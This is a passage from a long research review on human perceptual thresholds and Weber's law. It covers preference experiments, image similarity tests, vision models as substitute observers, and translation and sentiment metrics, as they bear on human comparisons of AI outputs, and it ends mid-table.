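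Harrison, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Ranking Visualizations of Correlation Using Weber's Law*, repeated the scatterplot experiment online with 88 people and again found a straight line. They then tested nine types of chart on 1,687 people, each with positive and negative correlations. They dropped six of the 18 combinations because more than a fifth of the thresholds were no better than guessing would produce. The other 12 roughly followed straight lines, but the lines differed greatly. For a positive correlation of 0.5, the fitted JND was about 0.09 with a scatterplot and 0.30 with a line chart. The way an AI system lays out two plans may likewise affect the threshold at least as much as the plans' quality does.

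The straight lines describe group averages. *Beyond Weber's Law* (Kay and Heer, 2015) reanalysed the same data person by person and found that a curve fitted better, with the JND shrinking by a constant percentage, rather than a constant amount, for each step up in correlation. So even here Weber's law is an approximation for groups. *From Vision Science to Data Science* (Chang, Yang and Procopio) argues that people judge correlation through simpler visual features that themselves follow Weber's law, so the law may come from those features rather than from correlation itself. A well-argued letter may not have any such feature.

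### Choices between snacks, images and colours

Shevlin and colleagues tested the prediction on things people value. In their first experiment, 44 students rated 144 snacks from 0 to 10 and then chose between pairs. Both snacks in a pair came from the same third of the student's ratings, so the student chose between two mediocre snacks, two decent ones or two favourites. A second experiment did the same with 50 students and abstract images. A choice was accurate if the student picked the option they had rated higher.

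The third experiment avoided ratings, where a one-point difference may not mean the same at 2 as at 9. Seventy students learned that twelve colours along a modified rainbow were worth 1 to 12 points. They then chose between groups of six coloured squares to earn points, which the researchers converted to cash. The low, middle and high sets of choices differed only in average value, and the values ran along the rainbow in the opposite direction for half the students.

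In all three experiments students chose faster when both options were more valuable. They were also clearly more accurate with the images and colours, but the overall trend towards greater accuracy with the snacks could easily have been chance. The drift diffusion model gave higher drift rates for more valuable options in five of six comparisons, which is the opposite of what a compressed scale predicts.

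The researchers also tested whether students chose more or less cautiously when they expected good options. Before half of the blocks of 15 choices, they told students whether the coming options would be of low, middle or high value. If people care less when both options are good, a high-value warning should make them hurry. It slowed them down compared with the effect of a middle-value warning, although this result was only marginal in two of the experiments. So the students seem to have treated choices between good options as more important.

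Shevlin and colleagues excluded 22 people who failed to do significantly better than chance, so the results leave out people who could not tell the options apart. A separate experiment with gambles did not show the same effects, they suspect because people saw the outcomes as numbers. They also accept that a $5 difference should intuitively be easier to notice between lunches than between cars, but point out that expensive goods tend to have more features to weigh.

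Pirrone and Tsetsos (2022) objected to the interpretation in *On multiple sources of value sensitivity*. They argued, according to *Reply to Pirrone and Tsetsos* (Shevlin, Smith and colleagues, 2022), that people may still be less sensitive to differences between valuable options but compensate by trying harder. They also suspected that the blocks of high-value choices had prompted this extra motivation.

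Shevlin and colleagues answered the second point with a new experiment. They gave 52 people the coloured squares again, but only in blocks that mixed all three value levels, and people were again faster and more accurate when the values were higher. On the first point, they replied that the two accounts predict the same behaviour. They also questioned why anyone would try harder at high values, since people gained no more from a correct choice there than at low values.

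The reply is enough for someone who only wants to know how accurate these students were, but the explanation matters for predicting other people's choices. If the students did better because they tried harder, the advantage could vanish for someone who is tired or doesn't care, such as a person labelling their fortieth pair of drafts. Motivation might also work through attention. *Motivation biases behavior but not perception* (2026) reports four experiments in which value changed where people looked, and where they looked explained the differences in their sensitivity. Similarly, a reader might be more sensitive to differences between two promising drafts because they look at them more closely.

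### A reanalysis of 40 datasets

*High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy* (Pirrone, Sala and Evans, 2025) combines 40 datasets in which people chose between two options at their own pace. The choices involved brightness, numbers, gambles, options that people liked to different degrees, and abstract symbols with learned values. For each dataset, the researchers estimated how the options' combined value affected speed and accuracy when the difference between them stayed the same.

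The table converts their averages into the effect of raising the combined value by one standard deviation. The last column shows the new accuracy of someone who was previously right 75% of the time.

| Options | Datasets | Change in response time | Accuracy, from 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 7 | −2.4% | 69.9% |
| Numbers and gambles | 7 | −0.6% | 74.6% |
| Snacks, posters and other preferences | 21 | −4.5% | 75.5% |
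| Symbols with learned values | 5 | −4.6% | 75.3% |

Among the effects on accuracy, only the fall for brightness is statistically significant. People chose faster between better options in every category except numbers, where the effect on speed was close to zero. For preferences, the average effect on accuracy is also small, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74.5% to 76.5% on the table's scale.

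Results varied around that average. Of the 21 preference datasets, five showed accuracy rising with value at the 5% significance level, two showed it falling, and the rest showed no significant change. Shevlin and colleagues' abstract images produced the largest rise, equivalent to accuracy going from 75% to about 79%, while their gambles produced a fall. Their finding may well hold for their images and colours, but it is not a general rule about valuable options.

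When two options were equally valuable, people still chose faster if both were worth more. Neither option was better, so greater sensitivity could not have helped, and improved discrimination can't be the whole explanation for the speed. Pirrone and colleagues showed by simulation that one model can produce faster choices with either higher or lower accuracy. In this model, evidence for each option suppresses evidence for the other and gradually leaks away, while the amount needed for a decision falls over time. They call this preliminary, and because the model can fit both outcomes, it does not predict which one to expect for a new kind of option.

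The preference datasets also have a measurement problem. If people space their ratings by how easily they can tell options apart, so that one point always means one noticeable step, accuracy for a one-point gap would be the same everywhere on the scale, even if Weber's law held perfectly for the underlying value. Experiments with objective values avoid this problem, but there are few of them, and Pirrone and colleagues ask for more. The evidence so far is enough to reject the assumption that accuracy must fall as options get better, but not to show that thresholds for value are constant.

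### Equal advantages at the low and high ends of a scale

A preregistered experiment found some compression when people chose between products described by numbers. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that proposes theories of choice, designs experiments and tests them on people online. One of its theories was that people give less weight to a one-point difference in expert ratings when both ratings are high than when both are low. The researchers then tested this theory on new participants.

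In one task, 100 people chose between products that four experts had rated. For example, one product was rated 1, 4, 2 and 2, and the other 0, 5, 2 and 2. Each product is ahead by one point on one rating, but the first product's advantage is at the low end of the scale (1 versus 0). People picked the product with the low-end advantage 58.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 62.1%). Some may have done so only to avoid a product that an expert had rated zero.

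In another task, which is closer to the question about drafts, the researchers kept the differences between two products the same but raised the ratings, for example from (2, 0, 1, 1) against (0, 2, 1, 1) to (5, 3, 4, 4) against (3, 5, 4, 4). People chose the predicted product 77.4% of the time at the low level and 74.5% at the high level. The drop is in the direction Weber's law suggests and was significant in the planned one-sided test (p = 0.036), but the two-sided confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 6.1 percentage points. If the same held for drafts, people would choose slightly less consistently between good ones, and it would take hundreds of comparisons to notice the change.

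The two tasks also measure different things. The first shows how people trade one advantage against another, and a person could make those trades on a compressed scale while choosing with perfect consistency. Only the second measures whether choices become less decisive when all the options improve.

### Choices that vary because values shift

All of the preference experiments count a choice as an error if it contradicts an earlier rating. But the person's preference may have changed since the rating. Thurstone's model treats such a change as noise, even though the person detected the difference and chose the option they preferred at the time.

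*Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) looked for such shifts in the choices of 30 people. Each person first said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, from nothing to $3, and then made 210 choices between pairs. They picked the snack with the higher stated price only 64% of the time. For 26 of the 30 people, their other choices predicted a choice better than the stated prices did, so part of the inconsistency came from the stated prices.

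Some of the rest came from values that changed during the session. The researchers showed 60 of the pairs twice, and people were more likely to repeat their choice when the two showings were close together. Fixed values with independent noise on every trial would not produce this pattern. People's memory of their earlier answer might explain part of it, since memory also fades with time.

To follow the shifts, the researchers raised a snack's value by a fixed amount each time a person chose it and lowered it by the same amount each time the person rejected it. The best-fitting amount averaged $0.18, so a single choice widened the gap between the two snacks by $0.36, more than a tenth of the price range. The updated values predicted choices better than the stated prices did. They also predicted response times, which the researchers had not used to calculate them. Zylberberg and colleagues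 conclude that people partly construct a value while deciding. For example, someone who sees French fries may realise that they want something salty, which also affects their next few choices.

The same can happen with the tenant's letters. The tenant prefers the firm draft on a cold evening without heating, and the softer one the next morning after a friendly call from the landlord. A researcher who saw only the two picks might wrongly conclude that the tenant couldn't tell the drafts apart. Conversely, if the first pick was a guess but made the tenant like that draft more, the tenant will pick it again, and the researcher will see a stable preference that didn't exist before the first pick.

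### From snacks to long texts

People in Shevlin and colleagues' experiments spent a little over two seconds on each choice, and those in Rensink and Baldridge's took 1.6 seconds on average to compare two scatterplots. They could take in both options almost at once, which someone comparing two twelve-page plans can't do. None of these experiments measured whether the noise that comes from comparing such long documents increases with quality. It might increase indirectly if better plans are longer or more intricate, just as expensive goods have more features, but then the cause would be complexity rather than anything like Weber's law.

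People may also find excellent drafts hard to rank simply because the drafts differ less. If two versions of a letter both make the complaint clearly, cite the right clause and set a deadline, there is little room for one to be better. When readers split almost evenly between excellent drafts but show clear majorities between poor ones, a researcher needs an independent measure of the gap between drafts to tell whether the threshold has grown or the gap has shrunk. A light meter provides that measure for brightness, but a researcher studying letters would have to create the gap deliberately, for instance by adding the same factual error to one of two weak drafts and to one of two strong drafts. Even then, the error might do more harm in an otherwise convincing letter.

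The results on speed are probably the easiest to apply to drafts. In most of these tasks, people chose faster when the options were good, even if they were equally good. If the same is true of drafts, a quick pick between two strong ones is weak evidence that the person saw a clear difference. A developer who gave fast picks extra weight, assuming that the better output had been obvious, would also give extra weight to guesses between two drafts that people liked equally.

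## Same-or-different experiments with images

Among complex outputs, images have allowed the most direct tests of whether people can see a difference, because software can blur a photograph by an exact amount and people can compare two images in seconds. No instrument measures text in a comparable way. The usual method is a same-or-different task, in which a person sees two images and says whether they are identical.

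A same-or-different question has a correct answer, but a question about preference may not. If one image is an altered copy of the other, "same" is wrong whichever image the person prefers. Even asking which of two images looks more like a third leaves room for interpretation. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), Zhang, Isola and colleagues give the example of a red circle, which resembles a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, a 2026 paper on image comparison, avoids this ambiguity by telling people which aspect to judge.

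Answers in same-or-different experiments depend on how cautious a person is, a drawback that forced choice avoids. Researchers therefore include identical pairs, because the share that a person calls different shows how readily that person gives that answer.

### Damaged image patches

Zhang and colleagues wanted a formula that predicts how similar two images look to people. They cut 64-by-64-pixel patches from photographs and altered them with noise, blur, colour shifts, small displacements or compression, or ran them through neural networks that left flaws typical of such networks. People recruited online saw the original for one second and, after a quarter-second gap, the altered patch for another second. Three people judged whether the patches in each of 9,600 pairs were the same or different.

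Participants called 27.9% of the altered pairs the same. Each person also judged 40 check pairs, of which 32 were identical and 8 included a patch with heavy noise. A perfect observer would have called 80% of the check pairs the same, but participants called only 70.4% the same. Even if they got all the noisy pairs right, they called 12% of the identical pairs different. If they were equally likely to say "different" when they couldn't see an alteration, they missed about 32% of the alterations, slightly more than the raw 27.9%.

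Zhang and colleagues' "JND test" doesn't measure a JND in the usual sense. The 27.9% is an average over hundreds of kinds of damage at many strengths, and it would have been higher if the damage had been milder. To find a threshold, they would have needed to measure a separate psychometric function for each kind of damage, such as the share of people who notice each amount of blur.

In the main experiment, people chose which of two altered patches was closer to the original. The paper reports 73.9% consistency, but its formula counts each person as agreeing with their own vote, so five people who all guessed would average 60%. Without this self-agreement, two people agreed about 67% of the time. Many of the choices were probably near-ties, and in others people may have been judging different aspects of the patches.

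The researchers then tested how well different formulas predicted people's choices. Simple pixel comparisons matched the choices about 63% of the time. Comparing how neural networks trained to recognise objects responded internally to the two patches matched them 67% to 69% of the time. Formulas that predicted these choices well also tended to be good at predicting which altered pairs people would call the same. This suggests that the choices reflected something people saw, and not only the aspect they had decided to judge.

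### Different pictures from the same prompt

When people choose between AI-generated images, the images usually differ in details such as which way a dog is facing or the shape of a chair's back, rather than in sharpness. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) studied differences of this kind in *DreamSim*. They used Stable Diffusion, an AI system that turns text into images, to generate 100,000 sets of three images. Each set came from a single prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by the name of an object or place.

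People saw a reference image and chose which of two other images was more similar to it. The researchers collected votes in ten rounds and dropped a set of three images as soon as anyone disagreed. They kept the 20,019 sets with at least six unanimous votes and named the collection NIGHTS.

This filter removed most of the near-ties. If people had guessed on every set, only about 3% would have passed the filter after six votes. A set on which three-quarters of people agree would have passed about 18% of the time. NIGHTS therefore consists of clear cases, and its results provide little evidence about the choices people find hardest.

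Fu and colleagues ran a same-or-different test in which they showed people four images, one after another, for half a second each. The third image was either an exact repeat or a variation of the first, and the fourth was either an exact repeat or a variation of the second. Another image always appeared between the two being compared, so participants had to rely on a first impression and short-term memory. They judged 20.4% of the variations to be identical to the reference, although the variations were separate pictures rather than damaged copies.

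The researchers also used NIGHTS to train DreamSim, which combines three neural networks to measure how different two images look. DreamSim matched people's choices on 96% of the NIGHTS sets held back for testing, compared with 91% for the same networks before this training. Foreground objects affect its measurements more than the background does.

A DreamSim distance can't serve as a threshold by itself, because a large distance doesn't guarantee a visible difference. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) made tiny changes to images, chosen to increase the DreamSim distance. The altered images looked identical to the originals, but the distance between them was as large as between pictures of quite different things. Such changes are unlikely to arise by accident.

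### Scenes generated from a few glances

Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but that people judge to be the same. The term comes from research on colour vision. In *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding*, Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026) tried to produce metamers of whole photographs with an AI system, MetamerGen.

The MetamerGen study tracked the eyes of 45 people over 300 trials each. A person looked freely at a photograph until their eyes had rested on 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 places. The screen then went blank for five seconds while MetamerGen generated a new version of the scene. It received detailed information about the places where the person had looked, but only a blurred copy of everything else, and filled in the missing detail. The person then saw either the original or the generated scene for a fifth of a second and answered "same" or "different".

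People judged 29.4% of the generated scenes to be the original. For another 12 people, the researchers gave the system details from random places instead of the places where each person had looked. The rate for this group was 27.7%, which was not significantly different.

The blurred copy mattered much more than the detailed places. In a follow-up experiment with 10 new viewers, scenes generated from the blurred copy alone passed as the original 45.8% of the time, compared with 8.4% for scenes generated from the detailed places alone. People seem to have remembered the layout of the scene and accepted plausible details within it.

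DreamSim distance and agreement in the apparent depth of the scene both predicted which scenes people accepted. Pixel similarity did not, since its distribution was almost the same for accepted and rejected scenes. Raina and colleagues therefore advise researchers who want to control how often people say "same" to select images by DreamSim distance.

But eight measured features together explained only 3.9% of the variance in the answers (R² = 0.039). If the average chance of a "same" answer is 29%, the chance is roughly 38% for a scene whose features are one standard deviation more favourable than average, and 20% for a scene whose features are one standard deviation less favourable. A researcher could use the features to raise or lower the average rate across many scenes, but not to predict whether a particular person will answer "same" for a particular scene. Some of the unexplained variance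 must be noise in single yes-or-no answers, which no measure of the images could predict.

Some "different" answers may also have had little to do with memory, because a viewer who noticed that a scene looked artificial could reject it without remembering the original. People accepted scenes more often when the generated version had stronger edges and textures than the original, which the researchers attribute to greater realism. To limit such rejections, they left out photographs with people, clocks or printed text, which their system drew badly.

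### Brief viewing, delays and readiness to say "same"

People can't move their eyes to a second place in a fifth of a second, and they can forget details in five seconds. Both limits probably made people answer "same" much more often than they would have with the two scenes side by side, though the experiments don't show how much more often.

| Experiment | Viewing time | Between the two images | Altered pairs called the same |
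|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, damaged patches | 1 s each | 0.25 s gap | 27.9% |
| Fu and colleagues, images from one prompt | 0.5 s each | Another image | 20.4% |
| Raina and colleagues, main experiment | Free viewing, then 0.2 s | 5 s blank | 29.4% |
| Raina and colleagues, follow-up | Free viewing, then 0.2 s | 5 s blank | 54.5% |

The first three rates can't be compared directly, because the images differ as well as the timing. None of these experiments changed the delay while keeping the images the same.

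The last two rows are easier to compare because MetamerGen worked the same way in both and the viewers came from the same population. The rate of "same" answers still rose from 29.4% to 54.5% in the follow-up, which shows how unstable such a rate can be. The researchers suspect that people became readier to say "same" because the follow-up included scenes that were obviously wrong, which made the better ones look close to the original by comparison. In a simple model, a person says "same" whenever the difference they perceive falls below some limit, and the rise corresponds to raising that limit by about 0.65 standard deviations of the noise. The same shift would raise someone's recognition of true repeats from 80% to 93%. The follow-up had only 10 viewers, so some of the change could also come from who took part.

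A statement such as "people can't tell 30% of these images apart" is incomplete without the share of identical pairs that the same people called the same. It also may not hold for a different mix of images. For example, a person who has just rejected three terrible drawings may well accept a fourth that they would have questioned on another day.

Forced choice reduces this problem and also works with a delay. In *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Naturalistic Images Using Stable Diffusion*, Pettini, Bogler and colleagues (2024) generated 108 series of ten images that changed gradually, for instance from one picture of a fish on a reef to a slightly different one. They first ordered the images with a software measure of similarity, then corrected the order using comparisons made by 1,113 people. The two orderings agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

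Another 240 people had two seconds to memorise one image from a series. After an eight-second wait, they saw that image and a similar one in turn, then chose the one they had memorised. Their accuracy fell steadily as the other image became more similar, as a psychometric function would predict. People improved with practice, but the more similar images remained harder.

Pettini and colleagues also found sudden visual jumps in some generated series, even when they divided the path between two images into 1,000 steps. The software's distances were hard to compare between series, so the same distance might look larger or smaller between two fish than between two chairs. A threshold expressed in such distances may therefore apply only to the scene used to measure it.

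By contrast, people can see very small changes if they have enough time and the images alternate in the same place, so that only the changed part flickers. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, measured the smallest change at which 12 people could see flicker. On average, people could detect blur, or a patch covering part of the picture, at little more than the weakest of 50 levels. A user who flips between two versions of an image on a screen is in a similar position, while one who saw the other version yesterday is closer to Raina and colleagues' participants.

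### AI models as substitute observers

Tests with people are slow, so researchers have asked whether AI models that accept images could replace human participants. Chen and colleagues compared their 12 participants with 20 such models. They gave each model an original image and an altered copy and asked, for example, whether the contrast differed noticeably. They set the model's threshold at the weakest change for which it answered "yes" and gave an explanation consistent with that answer, as long as it did the same at the next stronger levels.

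The table shows some of the average thresholds for people and for the two models that did best overall. Lower numbers mean greater sensitivity. The scale has 100 levels for JPEG compression and 50 for everything else.

| Type of change | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| JPEG compression | 52.7 | 41.3 | 44.4 |
| Noise | 2.2 | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| Contrast | 3.4 | 15.0 | 15.6 |
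| Patch covering part of the image | 1.0 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| Faint text over the image | 1.7 | 25.2 | 20.4 |
| Camera angle | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The models performed about as well as people on blur and camera angle, detected compression at lower levels, and did far worse on faint text, so no single correction would convert their thresholds to human ones.

The human and model thresholds are also less directly comparable than the table makes them look, because people watched for flicker while the models answered a question in words. The wording of that question affected the thresholds. When it named the type of change, four models' thresholds for blur fell by an average of 38%. Because the procedure only compared images that differed, a model that tends to answer "yes" could also get a low threshold without detecting much. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, reported contrast differences far more often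 than larger models of the same family, which could be because it detected them better or because it was more inclined to answer "yes".

*OddGridBench* (2026) tested 19 models on finding the odd item in a grid, and their accuracy rose gradually with the size of the difference, as people's does. Jenkin, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Psychovisual Experimentation Using mLLMs as Observers*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to compare pairs of images that differed in sharpness or noise. Its answers to individual pairs were probabilistic, and more uncertain for sharpness than for noise. The JNDs they calculated were proportional to the relative quality of the images, much as Weber's law would suggest. This pattern in one model is not evidence that people's thresholds for the same images grow in the same way.

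These models are now old, and newer ones see more. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the best models of June 2026 did about as well as people in their twenties and thirties at telling real portraits from generated ones. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 beat the young adults' average. But some models leaned towards one answer more strongly than any person did, and their confidence was mostly a poor guide to whether they were right. So a model that sees more than a person may still answer differently.

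A more sensitive model can be a worse substitute for people if it reacts to differences they don't see. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models had to pick at random from a row of four roses. The roses were identical except for a 1% blur on the edge of the third, too slight for a person to notice without deliberate comparison. Claude 4.6 picked the blurred rose in 44 of 50 trials in English and all 50 in Chinese. GPT-5.1 spread its choices more widely, and two other models favoured the second rose. The paper attributes Claude's result to the blur, but any habit of picking the third item would also have contributed.

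A design tool could use a model like these to remove options that its users can't tell apart. If the model were too sensitive, the tool would keep offering choices between images that look the same to everyone. If the model missed faint text, the tool would drop an image that any user could see was different.

### Seeing a difference and having a preference

A café owner asks an AI system for a new logo and gets two versions of a coffee cup, one with a slightly thicker handle. Even if the owner can't see the difference, same-or-different experiments can't establish that the owner has no preference between them. Raina and colleagues' viewers never said which scene they liked, and Zhang and colleagues' viewers never said which patch they liked.

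An owner who answered "same" about the two images on a screen might still have a preference that only shows up later. Both handles look fine on a large sign, but the thin one may disappear when printed on a paper cup, and the owner would then clearly prefer the thicker one. An answer of "same" also doesn't prove that the owner would pick at random. Peirce and Jastrow did better than chance at comparing weights even when they had no confidence in their answers, though none of these image experiments tested whether the same happens with pictures.

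People can also tell two images apart without preferring either one. They could distinguish most of MetamerGen's scenes from the originals, but someone who needs a picture of a kitchen for a website may be equally happy with either version.

The relevant viewing conditions depend on who will be looking. The owner can compare the two logos side by side for as long as they like, while a regular customer sees only one and compares it with a memory of last week's. A test with a delay and a short second look therefore suits a designer who wants to modernise the old logo without customers noticing. If the aim is to offer the owner a real choice, participants in that test will miss differences that the owner can easily see.

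Software that measures the visual distance between images could help a design tool avoid offering near-copies, but it measures how similar their features are, not how much they differ in quality. If two posters differ only by one digit in the café's phone number, a tool that deletes one of every close pair might delete the one with the correct number. The MetamerGen results don't cover this case because the researchers excluded images with printed text.

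In *Seeing Eye to AI?*, Long, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2025) tested similarity measures on charts, using neural networks trained on photographs. The measures matched people's judgments fairly well for whole scatterplots and for the size of marks, but poorly for colour and shape. If an AI system offers two versions of a sales chart that differ only in their colours, such a measure may be wrong about how different they look to the person choosing. It also doesn't measure which version makes a fall in sales easier to see.

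## How human agreement rises with measured differences in text and documents

Unlike image researchers, text researchers usually work with differences that already exist between outputs, because they can't make a letter exactly 10% less persuasive. They score each output, group pairs of outputs by the gap between their scores, and calculate how often people pick the higher-scoring output in each group. The resulting agreement curve looks like a psychometric function.

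A text's score comes from other people or from software, and it may be wrong. If people split evenly between two texts with different scores, they may have missed a real difference, or there may have been no difference to notice.

### The smallest perceptible difference in sentiment

In *Capturing Reliable Fine-Grained Sentiment Associations by Crowdsourcing and Best–Worst Scaling*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) measured how positive or negative words and short phrases sound to native speakers. They showed people four terms at a time and asked them to pick the most positive and the most negative, with ten people answering each question. A term's score is the share of times people picked it as most positive minus the share as most negative, so scores run from −1 to 1. For example, "would be very easy" scored 0.431 and "did not harm" scored 0.194.

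The researchers then grouped pairs of terms with similar score gaps and counted how often people's answers put the higher-scoring term first. Agreement reached about 90% at a gap of 0.4, a fifth of the scale.

The least perceptible difference was defined as the gap from which agreement is reliably above 50%, meaning that the lower limit of a 99.9% confidence bound stays above 50%. It was 0.069 for general English, 0.080 for English tweets and 0.087 for Arabic tweets.

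These thresholds are much smaller than a JND at the 75% level. If the agreement curve follows a cumulative normal distribution and passes through 90% at a gap of 0.4, it reaches 75% at about 0.21. At 0.069, a difference the researchers call perceptible, agreement is only 59%, which is close to an even split. "Would be very easy" and "did not harm" are 0.24 apart, slightly more than one JND.

The smallest gap that would count as perceptible under the researchers' criterion also depends on how many answers they collect. The table shows that gap for different numbers of answers, using the same assumed curve.

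| Answers at each size of gap | Agreement needed | Smallest "perceptible" gap | Gap for 75% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 51.5% | 0.01 | 0.21 |

People are equally sensitive in every row. The three published thresholds are in the order this effect would produce, with the lowest for the largest set (3,207 terms) and the highest for the smallest (1,367 terms). That may be a coincidence, since the sets also differ in language and vocabulary.

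Another problem is that the same answers determined both the scores and the agreement. If several people happen to pick one of two equally positive terms, its score rises, and those same people are counted as agreeing with the score. Agreement would then exceed 50% even without a real difference. The researchers could have largely avoided this by calculating the scores from five of the ten answers and the agreement from the other five.

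The choice of threshold affects what counts as a change in meaning. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017), by the same researchers, counts a term's sentiment as changed if adding a word shifts its score by at least 0.069. Negators such as "never" lowered the score of 264 out of 265 positive words by at least that much. Adverbs such as "very" and "fairly" changed 318 out of 435, but the average change was only 0.20. That is just under one JND, so a typical reader would misjudge which version was more positive about a quarter of the time. The lower threshold suits a linguist studying whether an adverb has any effect on readers in general, but the higher one is needed to judge whether one tenant will notice that a letter says "very disappointed" instead of "disappointed".

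### Score gaps between translation systems

Researchers in machine translation have collected far more data of this kind. They often score translations with automatic metrics. For years the standard one was BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human translation. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) asked how far apart two systems' scores on such a metric have to be before people notice that one system is better.

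The study used human ratings for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. For each size of metric gap, it took the 300 pairs with gaps closest to that size, calculated how often the system with the higher metric score also had the higher average human rating, and then fitted a smooth curve to the results. The table shows some of the gaps. ChrF compares sequences of characters instead of words, while Comet-22 and CometKiwi-22 are neural networks trained to predict human ratings.

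| Metric | 55% agreement | 65% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.52 | 1.06 | 1.79 | 3.35 | Never |
| ChrF | 0.33 | 0.76 | 1.28 | 2.12 | 3.05 |
| Comet-22 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

The 75% column does not give JNDs for readers, because each system's human rating is an average over many sentences, which removes much of the noise in individual judgments. One system can be reliably better on average by an amount that a person would rarely notice in a single sentence.

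The left side of the table is also less reliable than the right. The fitted curve always starts at half its maximum, and BLEU's curve never reaches 90%, so it must start at 45% or below. That would mean people tend to prefer the lower-scoring system when the gap is tiny, which is more likely an artifact of the formula than a real preference.

The same BLEU gap predicts human rankings much better for related systems than for unrelated ones. A gain of 2 BLEU points matched people's ranking about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams had built unrelated systems. Most of this difference probably comes from BLEU itself. CometKiwi, tested against the same human ratings, remained fairly accurate for unrelated systems, which would not have happened if those ratings had been close to random. BLEU can misjudge unrelated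 systems because two good translators can choose different words, and only one of them may match the reference translation. People may also find related systems easier to compare, as Tversky and Russo's inmates did with rectangles of similar shape.

Agreement was lower for newer systems. Across all pairs, BLEU matched people's ranking 73.9% of the time for systems from 2019 to 2021 and 61.3% of the time for those from 2022 and 2023. CometKiwi fell from 84.3% to 74.5%. Newer systems may be closer in quality, but the researchers had also added new subjects and changed how people rated the translations. They also asked whether going from 20 to 21 BLEU matters as much as going from 60 to 61, which is the question behind Weber's law, but did not have enough data to answer it.

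Earlier work found BLEU less reliable. In *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020), a difference of 1 to 2 BLEU points corresponded to a statistically significant improvement in human ratings only about half the time. This test was stricter than that of Kocmi and colleagues, who checked only the direction of the difference in human ratings. Mathur and colleagues also found that people rated one system significantly better in about half of the pairs whose BLEU scores did not differ significantly.

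They also warned against reading too much into results for a few closely matched systems. For German-to-English translation, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was perfect for the systems ranked second to fifth but −1, an exact reversal, for the top four. When systems are that close, chance variation in the ratings can produce either result.

### Closer systems and smaller errors

More recent translation studies suggest that close comparisons have become common. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares nine systems whose average human scores ranged from 78.6 to 90.9 out of 100. On metrics that work without a reference translation, the same systems' scores spanned just 3% to 6% of each scale, so small fluctuations could change the ranking. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) reports a similar problem with translated speech. Automatic metrics ranked the outputs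 for a single item poorly, probably because many outputs were nearly tied, but were reliable enough for comparing systems' averages.

As translations improve, the remaining differences increasingly consist of minor errors. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), people agreed with each other about the number of minor errors much more than AI models agreed with people, especially for Chinese-to-English translations. On overall scores for that language pair, however, one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. A metric can therefore match human judgments of overall quality but not of the minor errors that separate the best translations.

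People are inconsistent too. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a human annotator picked the better of two translations roughly 67% to 75% of the time, depending on which aspect of quality the researchers used to rank them. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, three human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.69 to 0.72. Three AI models' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.79 to 0.86) than with one of the human raters' scores (0.59 to 0.70). The models may have agreed so well partly because they made the same mistakes.

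### Errors in the score and errors by the reader

An agreement curve mixes the reader's errors with errors in the score. Suppose that among pairs with a measured gap of m, the true quality gaps average m but vary around it with standard deviation τ. If the noise in a reader's comparison has standard deviation s, as in Thurstone's model, the share of readers who pick the higher-scoring text is

p = Φ( m / √(s² + τ²) )

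Errors in the score therefore flatten the curve in the same way as noise in the reader's judgment. The reader judges equally well in every row of the table.

| Error in the score (τ) | Agreement at a measured gap of one JND | Measured gap needed for 75% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 1 JND |
| Same as the reader's noise | 68% | 1.4 JNDs |
| Twice the reader's noise | 62% | 2.2 JNDs |

The 75% point on an agreement curve is therefore usually larger than the reader's JND. Researchers can't tell from the curve's shape how much of the excess comes from the score, but they can sometimes find out by recalculating the scores or testing a different metric against the same human choices, as Kocmi and colleagues did.

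Having several people judge the same pair also helps, but the results are easy to misread. If two readers each have a 75% chance of picking the better text, they are both right 56% of the time and both wrong 6% of the time, so they agree about 62% of the time. A metric that always picks the better text would agree with each of them 75% of the time. A metric can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it detects nothing that they miss.

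### AI judges of slides and research reports

Researchers increasingly use AI models to score outputs. In *ReFigBench*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026) had AI systems rebuild 1,000 figures from research papers as editable slides. GPT-5.4 scored each slide out of 100 for its text, structure, layout, editability and visual detail. People then saw the original figure and two slides, with a summary of each slide's editable parts, and picked the better slide or declared a tie. They declared ties in 30% of 4,270 comparisons.

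The table shows how often GPT-5.4 gave the higher score to the slide people picked, excluding pairs that people rated as ties. In the last column, each slide's score is the average of three separate scorings.

| Gap between the slides' scores | Agreement, one scoring | Agreement, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 46.7% | 53.2% |
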